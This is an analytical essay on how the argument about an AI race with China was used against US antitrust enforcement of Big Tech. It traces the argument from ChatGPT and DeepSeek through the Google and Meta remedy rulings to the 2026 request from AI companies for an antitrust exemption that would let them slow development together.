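On 30 November 2022, two weeks after AICOA's supporters wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model. Until then, people who made the China-race argument had mostly warned that foreign platforms would take American companies' users. From 2023 they warned that China would build more capable AI. This version relies much less on the replacement premise, since a laboratory's progress hardly depends on whether people prefer Instagram or TikTok, and much more on the scale premise, because the computing is expensive.

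### Why AI seemed to need very large companies

A company that wants to train a leading model needs thousands of specialised chips, data centres to run them in, a lot of data, and researchers, who are scarce and expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that GPT-4, then the company's best model, had cost more than $100 million to train. Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, while the Chinese developer Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and stock-market listing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that by 2026 American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres.

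Chips and capital support the scale premise better than the consumer data David S. Lee emphasised in 2019, because a government can order a company to share data far more easily than it can build a data centre.

AI also made the argument more urgent. After ChatGPT, as Transformer recounts, some Washington policymakers came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most mental work, might arrive soon and suddenly, giving whoever built it first a "decisive strategic advantage." On that view, even a short delay could be disastrous, whereas a social network that loses users can win them back. But the Biden administration already had another way to protect the American lead, one that did not require shielding any American company from antitrust law. In October 2022 it had restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

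The history of the leading AI companies fits the scale premise less well. OpenAI and Anthropic both began outside Big Tech, and Anthropic's founders were researchers who left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. Google had the money, data and researchers, but OpenAI, a much smaller company, started the boom by releasing ChatGPT. Arrow's objection may partly explain this, since a chatbot that answers questions competes with Google's search results and advertisements.

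Both newcomers came to depend on Big Tech for money and computing, OpenAI on Microsoft and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. This supports a modest version of the scale premise, that frontier AI needs more capital than a start-up can easily raise alone. It does not follow that the investor must also be free to favour its own products or pay to be the default search engine. However, a remedy that reduced Google's search income would leave it less to spend on AI, and how much less depends on the remedy.

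Supporters of enforcement drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from Georgetown's CSET, agrees that the incumbents have a distinct advantage in building large models, and adds that they could use their control of computing, data, existing models and distribution to stifle competitors. It also warns of a "digital monoculture", an industry with so few developers that it would cope badly with economic shocks or technological surprises. The Open Markets Institute complained that AI talent was consolidating in a few firms, much as it had in search and social media.

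### The Schmidt commission

Much of this debate began before ChatGPT, in the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), the advisory body that CCIA quoted in 2021 on how data attracts users. A 2018 defence bill created the commission, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, chaired it. Its *Final Report* lists members including Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. In March 2021, The Washington Times quoted the commissioners' central message: "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". The chair and vice chair wrote in a letter published by NSCAI that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commissioners wanted more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls.

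VentureBeat reported that the commission saw consolidation in the AI industry as a threat to American technological competitiveness, even though its members might have been expected to defend the largest companies. It said a few Silicon Valley firms were drawing skilled people away from start-ups and government, and the cost of computing meant that "AI startups have narrowing paths to growth in the United States." CCIA left out this argument when it cited the commission to oppose the platform bills.

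Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, took the same side at the commission's 2021 conference. Laskai and Foster (2024) quote him as saying that American technology leadership had to be "built on competition, not on concentration". They also note that American leadership by then depended heavily on the companies the administration was suing, which created a difficulty for it.

When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and its director, Ylli Bajraktari, started the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) with much the same aims. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cited this succession as evidence that the race had grown from a "sporadic talking point" into an "increasingly institutionalized position". Its *US-China AI Race* (2023) traces the change from Zuckerberg's notes and Sandberg's interview to CCIA's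 paper and the officials' letter. By then SCSP was calling technology platforms "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore".

One proposed remedy for the consolidation that worried the commission was the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of data and computing for researchers. AI Now objected that the government planned to rely on partnerships with private companies and would probably rent the computing from Big Tech. This is also a problem for Sitaraman's 2020 argument, because he had counted on public resources to supply what smaller firms lacked.

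AI Now explains the argument's origins more convincingly than its effects. The institute itself cited Biden's competition order as a sign that the government had not accepted the argument wholesale. The government used the race with China to justify spending and export controls, but its antitrust agencies kept suing Big Tech companies.

### The case for leaving Big Tech alone

Lina Khan, whom Biden had made chair of the FTC in 2021, became the main target of the new version of the argument. In *The FTC and DOJ are Aiding China's Tech Dominance Ambitions* (The National Interest, December 2023), Alexander B. Gray accused her of putting AI "in the FTC's crosshairs". He thought the largest companies' rapidly growing AI investment showed a thriving competitive market. He also complained that the FTC had sent officials to Europe to help enforce the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's rules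 for large platforms.

Heavy spending shows that the big companies were competing with one another, but it is weak evidence that anyone else could join them. Most of Gray's examples had nothing to do with AI. They included the lawsuit over Amazon's marketplace and the FTC's failed attempt to stop Microsoft from buying Activision, a video game publisher. Gray was managing partner of American Global Strategies, the consultancy that CCIA paid. The note about him under the article names the firm but does not mention CCIA.

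Atkinson stated the scale premise more fully in May 2024, in ITIF's *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China*. He expected the federal debt to lead to years of austerity and regarded the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American chipmaking, as a one-off. American companies would therefore have to pay for the research themselves while competing with state-backed Chinese rivals. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple had spent more on research and development in 2021 than the top 81 Chinese-owned firms combined. Smaller firms, Atkinson wrote, were "sitting ducks for Chinese technology predation because they lack scale and deep pockets".

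The budget argument is serious and bears directly on Sitaraman's hope for public funding. The spending comparison is less helpful than it looks. Carlson had compared the same five companies with all Chinese research spending, public and private, and on that measure they were far behind. The size of the American advantage therefore depends on which Chinese spending is counted. If the advantage is as large as Atkinson's figure suggests, the United States can also more easily absorb a remedy that costs one company some of its income. The totals also cover all of these companies' research, including work on phones and warehouses.

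Atkinson also disputed the common claim that the government's case against Microsoft had helped Google and Facebook grow. He wrote that the settlement won final approval only in June 2004, and that by the end of that year Google had gone public, Facebook existed and Amazon had tested its first cloud service. But the DOJ had sued in 1998, and those who credit the case usually mean that Microsoft behaved more cautiously while it was fighting in court, which the date of final approval can't disprove.

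The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, published several pieces on the subject. In one, *Innovation and Antitrust in Competition with China*, James A. Lewis agreed that some of the companies' practices were clearly anticompetitive, that ending self-preferencing was essential, and that good research shows antitrust measures can increase innovation. But he objected that the gains come slowly, and that China might "pull irreversibly ahead" while the American system recovered. He therefore wanted the FTC and DOJ to put national security first, and warned that blocking acquisitions of start-ups, or partnerships with them, would discourage innovation. He concluded that the United States should not harm its "de facto national champions" during the contest, though it might be able to test antitrust policy some years later.

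This is a better argument than Gray's because it allows for long-run benefits from competition. But it depends on the losses coming before those benefits and being permanent, and Lewis did not estimate either. He also called the idea that America was falling behind China "suspect", which makes a permanent near-term defeat harder to believe. Remedies are also slow: the DOJ sued Google in October 2020 and did not file its detailed remedy proposal until November 2024. However, a lawsuit can distract managers long before a court orders anything.

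In May 2024 Lewis and his colleagues extended the case in a CSIS white paper, *Beyond Economics*, warning that breaking up national champions could cede leadership in AI and quantum computing to China. They cited some evidence against their position, such as a study suggesting that start-ups become less innovative when they expect a large company to buy them. They also counted China's 2021 fine on Alibaba among the regulatory tools Beijing had used to strengthen its technology companies. But if an antitrust fine can be part of a policy that strengthens Chinese companies, it is not obvious why enforcement must weaken American ones. They answered that Chinese regulators follow the central government's directions and rarely face a challenge, while an American case takes years.

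Three days later, in CSIS's *The Wrath of Khan*, William Reinsch reduced the argument to a slogan, "hurting Apple helps Huawei." Lewis had written only that it "may" do so in the near term. The slogan returns to the replacement premise, with phones in place of social networks, and has little to do with who trains the best model. Reinsch also argued that the breakups of Standard Oil and AT&T had produced American competitors, whereas today's companies face Chinese ones. But AT&T's equipment business had also faced foreign rivals, and they gained from the breakup, so the precedent supported his case more than he acknowledged. Writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, Skroejer soon cited the white paper in lobbying against "harmful antitrust regulations".

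### Khan's reply and the FTC's inquiry

Khan had answered this kind of argument in a speech at the Carnegie Endowment on 13 March 2024. Mintz's *FTC Chair Khan* (2024), a law firm's account of the event, quotes her main conclusion: "We need to choose competition over national champions." She told the story of IBM, AT&T and Japan much as Wu had, and extended it to AI, arguing that those cases had led to the internet economy and eventually to generative AI. According to Hujber, she recalled that Walter Wriston, then president of Citibank, had compared the suits of that era to breaking up the Yankees for being too successful.

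Two of her other arguments did not depend on the history. She said that monopolies may be good at small improvements but that breakthroughs have tended to come from outsiders. OpenAI fits that pattern reasonably well, at least until Microsoft invested in it. She also argued that relying on one company makes a country fragile. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Criticizes Boeing for Monopolization, Warns of 'Too-Big-to-Fail' Status* reports her example, Boeing, which became the only American maker of large commercial aircraft when it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

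Boeing shows that a national champion can decay, but its main rival, Airbus, is a champion that European governments built up. Khan had said that the champions Japan and Europe protected "fell behind and are long forgotten". That isn't true of Airbus, but she was talking about computing and telecommunications, where the claim is easier to defend. The Lexington Institute, a defence think tank, called her campaign "fundamentally misleading" in *Lina Khan's "National Champions" Canard*.

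Khan said the FTC was studying AI at every level, "from the chips to the cloud to the models to the downstream applications". She wanted to avoid repeating the early 2000s, when officials assumed fast-moving digital markets would correct themselves. She left open whether antitrust law would be enough or whether AI needed the kind of rules governments apply to infrastructure.

Part of this work had started seven weeks earlier, in January 2024, when the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their investments and partnerships. The FTC was conducting a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. A year later, FTC staff described deals that required the developers to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud services. Such a deal can speed up American AI by giving the developer computing it could not otherwise afford,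 but it can also tie a possible competitor to the company it might have displaced. Lewis stressed the first effect, and Khan stressed the second.

### Safety rules are a separate matter

In these years people also used the race with China to argue against AI safety rules, an argument easily confused with the one against antitrust. Its best-known statement is a June 2023 essay by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer quotes him as writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". The next month he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the argument worked well in Washington. He said he could have two conversations about AI with the "exact same person" that would "go very differently" depending on whether China came up (Mollman, 2023).

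Yet Andreessen also attacked protected incumbents in the same essay. In the text on the website of his firm, a16z, he compared AI regulation to Prohibition, which both sincere "Baptists" and profit-seeking "Bootleggers" had supported. He expected the bootleggers to win and large AI companies to get rules that kept competitors out. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* quotes his demand that big companies not be allowed to form a "government-protect cartel insulated from market competition".

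Someone can consistently cite competition with China as a reason to oppose safety rules but not antitrust enforcement. The case against safety rules depends on believing that they would slow American developers and that Chinese developers would not face similar ones. To oppose antitrust enforcement on the same grounds, one must believe that particular large companies have to stay whole and unrestricted. A start-up investor can easily accept the case against safety rules and reject the one against antitrust enforcement, since a small company may find safety rules harder to comply with than a large one does but gain from a lawsuit against Google.

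The 2024 campaign against California's SB 1047 belongs to the first kind and did not involve competition law. The bill would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill that September.

Other investors openly sided with the enforcers. On 27 February 2024 Khan spoke at RemedyFest, an event about digital markets, and thanked its hosts, Bloomberg Beta and Y Combinator, which both invest in start-ups (Khan 2024, *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan*). But investors and incumbents were never completely split. Andreessen sat on Meta's board, and venture investors often make their money by selling start-ups to the companies they complain about.

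### Google's answer to the Justice Department

In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. On 20 November the DOJ asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser and, under certain conditions, the Android operating system. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which opposed the case, said in its statement *Taxpayer Watchdog Slams Justice Department's Antitrust Overreach in Google Case* (2024) that the DOJ also wanted to ban contracts for default status and stop Google from investing in other search and AI ventures.

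Google's reply, *DOJ's staggering proposal would hurt consumers and America's global technological leadership*, put the new form of the argument in its title. The company said the proposal would "chill our investment in artificial intelligence" and threaten American leadership "at precisely the moment it's needed most". It also objected to sharing its innovations and Americans' search queries with "unknown foreign and domestic companies", much as CCIA had objected to the access rules in 2021. Data sharing is a specific risk, and a court can reduce it by deciding who qualifies and what they receive. Google gave no figure for the effect on AI investment and did not explain how selling Chrome would reduce its spending.

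Google did not mention China, but its allies did. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board wrote that the proposals "could benefit China". The trade group CCIA republished the passage on a campaign website, in *ICYMI The Wall Street Journal*, with Senator Rand Paul's warning that such cases help foreign companies "gain dominance". NetChoice, another trade group, said that America could lead in AI only if the government did not interfere.

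The claim about AI investment was strongest where the DOJ proposed to restrict such investment directly. Google had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and the proposed ban threatened that stake. A remedy intended to open the market could therefore also have taken money from one of the few companies challenging Google in AI.

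## DeepSeek and the court cases, from January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 was free for anyone to download, and it did about as well on mathematics and coding tests as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. People who made the China-race argument had predicted that China would catch up in AI, and they could now point to a Chinese model that nearly had. But DeepSeek seemed to have built R1 with less money than the scale premise implies is necessary.

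### What R1 cost

The $5.576 million figure that alarmed investors was the cost of training V3, the general model that DeepSeek had released in December 2024 and then trained further to make R1. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek calculated the figure from 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Altman had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train.

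DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also omits salaries and the price of buying chips. DeepSeek's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the American export controls of 2022. DeepSeek later put the extra training for R1 at $294,000. These figures cover only the final, successful training runs, and a newcomer repeating the work would have to pay for much more.

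On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 3.1 percent. Investors mainly feared that AI developers would need fewer chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expected the opposite and cited the Jevons paradox, the idea that total use of a resource rises when people use it more efficiently. The fall reflected expectations about Nvidia's sales, so it is poor evidence of how close China was to leading in AI.

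### Three readings of DeepSeek

Lina Khan, who had just left the FTC, responded in the New York Times on 4 February with *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants* (2025). She called DeepSeek "the canary in the coal mine", a warning that an industry without enough competition becomes vulnerable to Chinese rivals. She disputed the premise that American companies need scale to compete with China. The largest of them had cash, data and computing power, and Washington had banned the sale of the best chips to China, yet DeepSeek had challenged them "on the cheap". Khan acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how much more efficient DeepSeek's models were.

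Brookings' *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more powerful* (2025), which first appeared in TIME, added that Beijing had subsidised Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba as its AI champions, but a hedge fund's laboratory made the breakthrough. This is good evidence against relying on national champions, although Alibaba had some success too, since DeepSeek built some of the smaller versions of R1 on its open models.

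R1's success is weaker evidence that protected American incumbents had grown slow. R1 came close to a model from OpenAI, itself a young company, so DeepSeek had caught up with America's start-ups as well as its giants. R1's success also does not show that a breakup would have produced a cheaper American model.

Two defenders of Big Tech, ITIF and the trade group NetChoice, drew the opposite lesson. ITIF's *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?* warned that breaking up the leading companies "risks ceding AI supremacy to China". It argued that large companies had made the AI boom possible, since Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Amazon pioneered the cloud computing that start-ups rent. Khan had also cited the transformer, but as an invention that Google left largely unused until its researchers went elsewhere.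 Both accounts are right. Google could afford the research, as Schumpeter's followers would expect, but it also had a search business to protect, which in Arrow's view gives a company less reason to innovate.

ITIF also compared DeepSeek to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, and noted that President Eisenhower did not respond by breaking up the aerospace companies. He created NASA and the research agency now called DARPA, and spent heavily on research. But Sitaraman had also wanted public research money, alongside a breakup, so the comparison does not help much in choosing between his position and ITIF's. ITIF concluded that DeepSeek "does not vindicate or discredit antitrust policies", which is more careful than the rest of its article.

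NetChoice's *Lina Khan's FTC Played Right into China's Hands* blamed lawsuits for taking up time that companies could have spent outpacing China. But when R1 appeared, no court had imposed a remedy in any of the government's monopoly cases against Big Tech, so enforcement could have slowed the companies only by distracting them or stopping their deals. NetChoice offered no measure of the distraction and wrote that "we can only speculate what innovations could have taken place". Both groups also complained that the FTC had asked Temu, a Chinese shopping platform, about Amazon's pricing. Investigators often question a company's rivals, and neither group explained how questioning Temu helped Chinese AI.

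NetChoice had a better example in iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Amazon dropped its bid for the company in January 2024, and iRobot cut 31 percent of its staff. NetChoice expected Chinese manufacturers to gain, and in December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy and agreed to a takeover by its Chinese manufacturer, Picea. As with the NXP sale, an antitrust intervention ended with a Chinese company owning an American business. However, the European Commission had also objected to the deal, and a merger in household appliances has little bearing on whether breaking up Google would slow its AI research.

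Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, thought DeepSeek had disproved the case for enforcement. In *DeepSeek's Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy* (2025), he argued that regulators believed newcomers could not match Big Tech's data and computing power, but that DeepSeek had just found a way to compete without matching either. "Barriers that seem insurmountable are always temporary," he wrote. If so, competition will eventually end a monopoly without government action.

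R1 does show that a well-funded laboratory could enter the market for language models, but search is a different market. The court had found that Google protected its search monopoly partly by paying to be the default on phones and browsers, and a cheap model does not cancel those contracts. Anyone who calls a barrier temporary should also say how long it will last, because one that lasts fifteen years does plenty of harm before it falls.

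Jamison's reading also weakens the China-race argument, which he supported. If a small company can build a leading model cheaply, the United States has less reason to keep Google whole for the sake of AI. Yet he warned that breaking up companies "chokes their AI engines". Both claims can be true if the first company to reach a new capability must spend far more than those that follow. Jamison suggested this when he wrote that fundamental advances still take a lot of computing, and that competitors can copy them through distillation, training a new model on an existing model's answers. This would support part of the scale premise, but it would not show that the leader has to own a browser and an advertising exchange, since OpenAI owned neither.

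### Google lobbies the Justice Department

In November 2024, Google argued that the DOJ's proposed remedies would damage American technological leadership. Bloomberg reported that Google representatives met officials in the new administration in late February 2025 and urged them to drop the proposed breakup on national security grounds.

In March 2025, the DOJ and 38 state attorneys general dropped their demand that Google sell its AI investments, as Mintz (2025) reported, and asked instead for advance notice of new ones, but they still wanted the court to make Google sell Chrome. Google had argued that national security required it to keep the investments, but that argument may not have been decisive. Anthropic had told the court that losing Google's money would help OpenAI and Microsoft, and the DOJ said that a ban on such investments could have unintended consequences in a changing field.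 The concession also weakened Google's remaining case, because the DOJ no longer proposed to take money directly away from an American AI developer.

Google named China openly in April, as the trial on remedies began. In *DOJ's sweeping remedies would harm America's economy and technological leadership*, it described "a fiercely competitive global race with China" and said that a government-appointed committee would hold back its AI products. It also argued that the success of DeepSeek, a competitor, made the proposals unnecessary. This is Jamison's argument, and it fits awkwardly with the warning about China, because Google was using the same Chinese rival as evidence both that the market was healthy and that America was in danger.

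### The search remedies trial

The trial opened on 21 April 2025 before Judge Amit Mehta in Washington. David Dahlquist, a DOJ lawyer, urged him to ignore the national security argument, noting that AT&T and Microsoft had made the same argument in their remedy trials. Like EFF's 2021 comparison to AT&T, this precedent is a reason for scepticism but does not disprove the claim.

Google's main security witness was Heather Adkins, one of its vice presidents. According to Courthouse News' *Google warns of data security risks if Chrome is sold off* (2025), she described a 2009 attack in which Chinese hackers breached 20 American companies. Chrome blocked the attack for 42 of the 43 Google employees who clicked the hackers' links. The hackers got in through the other employee, who was using Internet Explorer. Adkins also said that several companies interested in buying Chrome, including OpenAI,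 Yahoo and Perplexity, had not signed a federal pledge on secure software design. But she had no explanation when the DOJ pressed her on Google's broader claim that a breakup would endanger national security.

Her evidence supports a narrower point, that a careless buyer could make Chrome less safe. A judge can reduce that risk by setting security conditions for the sale. The potential buyers she listed were all American, which does not fit the replacement premise.

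The DOJ's economist, Tasneem Chipty, testified that the proposed remedies could cut Google's share of search to 51 percent, from 88 percent in 2020. She thought Apple might take 18 percent if it entered the market. Mehta worried that he might replace Google's monopoly with a Microsoft one, and neither he nor Chipty predicted that a Chinese company would take Google's place.

Gail Slater, the Trump administration's head of antitrust at the DOJ, gave a political response outside the courtroom, saying in *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater Delivers Remarks Before Opening Arguments* that "nothing will advance AI faster than an open and competitive marketplace". She also warned that without a remedy Google would control new technologies such as AI for the next decade. She gave no more evidence for the effect on AI than Google had. Khan could have made the same speech, which suggests that the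 split over the China-race argument did not follow party lines.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against Big Tech, argued in *Don't buy what Google is selling* (2025) that Google itself was a security risk. She cited its advertising business with Chinese companies and a Wired investigation, which found that Google's advertising tools let companies target American officials who worked on national security. This is a real security problem, but a smaller advertising company could sell the same access. It is therefore a better argument for a privacy law, which Haworth also wanted, than for a breakup.

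### Meta's trial and the AI Action Plan

The FTC's case against Meta went to trial on 14 April 2025. The agency wanted Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which it said the company had bought to eliminate competition. Meta's public statements combined old and new versions of the China-race argument. The company complained that regulators were trying to break up an American company while the administration was trying to save Chinese-owned TikTok. It also said the regulators would weaken Meta just when the country needed it to compete with China in AI.

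In court, the FTC defined the market as services for keeping up with friends and family, where Meta's main rival was Snapchat. Meta replied that it competed with TikTok and YouTube for the same users' time, a defence that did not depend on TikTok's Chinese ownership.

In July 2025, while the judge was considering the case, the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan directed the FTC to make sure that investigations begun under Biden did not rest on legal theories that unduly burdened AI innovation. It also directed the agency to review its past orders and settlements, and to seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened it. This put a version of the China-race argument into federal policy, since the plan's stated purpose was to win the AI race.

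The clause had limited reach in antitrust because the DOJ was handling the Google cases and the FTC had sued Meta in 2020, before Biden took office. The FTC did cite the plan in December 2025, when it cancelled a consumer protection order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping customers produce fake reviews.

### How the judges decided

In his search remedies ruling of 2 September 2025, Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome, partly because Google had not used it to impose the illegal restraints, and ordered conduct remedies instead. Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, browser or Gemini app, though it can still pay for placement. It must also share some search data with qualified competitors, but companies that pose a national security risk do not qualify. That exclusion addresses much of Google's objection about "unknown"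 foreign recipients.

New competition from AI did influence Mehta, who wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. He found its developers better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. Writing for Google in *Read our statement on today's decision in the case involving Google Search*, Mulholland (2025) welcomed this as recognition that people had many more ways to find information. In a statement quoted in Digiday's *Angry and disappointed, if not surprised*, the DOJ instead stressed that the court had seen the need to stop Google from using "the same anticompetitive tactics for its GenAI products".

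None of this required Mehta to accept that a breakup would help China. He considered whether a sale or data sharing might weaken cybersecurity or expose Americans' data, according to *谷歌反垄断案背后* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. But no security experts assessed the effect on competition with China. His reasoning was closest to Jamison's, except that he pointed to ChatGPT rather than DeepSeek.

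On 18 November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. The FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the ruling, whatever its position had been when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp, and he found that the agency had not done so. He put TikTok and YouTube in the same market as Facebook and Instagram, relying partly on what people did when one service was unavailable. When TikTok briefly shut down in the United States in January 2025, for example, many of its users turned to Meta's apps.

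Chinese-owned TikTok therefore helped Meta avoid a breakup, because Boasberg found that competition from TikTok and other rivals meant Meta had no monopoly. Zuckerberg had made a different argument in his notes, warning that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies.

The last of the three rulings concerned advertising technology. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema had found that Google illegally tied AdX, its advertising exchange, to the software that publishers use to sell advertising space. The Department of Justice asked her to order the sale of AdX and argued that conduct remedies would turn the court and the plaintiffs into "ad tech bureaucrats". In a two-page order on 2 September 2026, she rejected the sale and the other structural proposals. She required Google to share information, work with competitors' systems and stop favouring its own products. PPC Land described the order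 while her full opinion was still under seal.

According to Huxiu, Brinkema's reason was that restoring competition did not need a large structural remedy. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire* quotes her as saying at closing arguments that a sale would probably be harder to enforce during an appeal, while conduct remedies could start at once.

Critics disagreed about why neither Google judge had ordered a breakup. In the interview *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup* (Hendrix, 2026), Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute called the remedies cowardice and blamed an "echo chamber" that Google had created in public debate. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University blamed the enforcers, who he thought had brought too few engineers to answer Google's claim that its systems were nearly impossible to separate. Kshirsagar's explanation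 is easier to check against the trial record. Lynn may be right that talk of an AI race made a breakup seem riskier, but the judges cited competition and practicality.

### A security review before enforcement

Since the courts had not weighed competition with China, some supporters of the argument proposed that the government do so before it sued. Pearl (2026) argued for this in *National Security Cannot Be an Afterthought in Antitrust Enforcement*, written for CSIS and dated 5 November. According to Huxiu's summary, security agencies would assess any planned action involving foundational technologies such as AI, chips and data centres. Antitrust officials would still do their usual analysis, and the government would use both assessments to decide whether to proceed, when, and with what remedy. *National Security and Competition Policy* (Surnow, 2026), also written for CSIS and dated 23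 November, proposed a two-test standard for judging the security effects of antitrust actions.

Pearl wanted companies to name the capability at risk and explain step by step how enforcement would damage it, and he wanted independent officials to check the claim. He did not want an exemption for Big Tech. Few earlier versions of the China-race argument would meet Pearl's standard. Sandberg named no capability, O'Brien's letter named several without explaining how enforcement would damage them, and Adkins could not explain this at trial.

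Huxiu's article points out that Pearl did not say who would decide if the two assessments disagreed, and that he inferred strategic strength from market size without showing how one produces the other. The reviewers would also need to be actually independent. CCIA's payments to O'Brien's firm show how easily a company's allies can present its arguments as neutral security advice, and a review before every major case would give them another opportunity to do so.

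### AI companies ask to slow down together

In autumn 2026 AI companies sought relief from antitrust law for nearly the opposite reason. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that they had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to let them slow AI development together. The legal problem differs from Google's or Meta's. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could be one.

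Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrower exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

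The administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the leading companies wanted to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that agree to develop more slowly also avoid the cost of competing. But whether a slowdown would make AI safer is a separate question, as is whether companies could lawfully arrange one without an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the second question to its contributors.

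For eight years Big Tech's defenders had said that antitrust enforcement would slow America down and let China win. Now companies were suspected of planning to slow down by agreement, and consumers had sued some of them, including Google. The industry wanted antitrust law to allow such agreements. Under the asymmetry premise, this is a poor idea because an American agreement would not bind Chinese developers. Anyone who supports it has to believe either that America's lead is big enough to give up some of it for safety, or that China would slow down too.

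Some cooperation does fit the older argument. Just Security argues that fear of antitrust liability discourages American laboratories from jointly defending their models against distillation, the copying method Jamison associated with DeepSeek. An exemption limited to that purpose would help protect the American lead. An exemption that let laboratories jointly delay new models would reduce the lead unless Chinese developers also held back.
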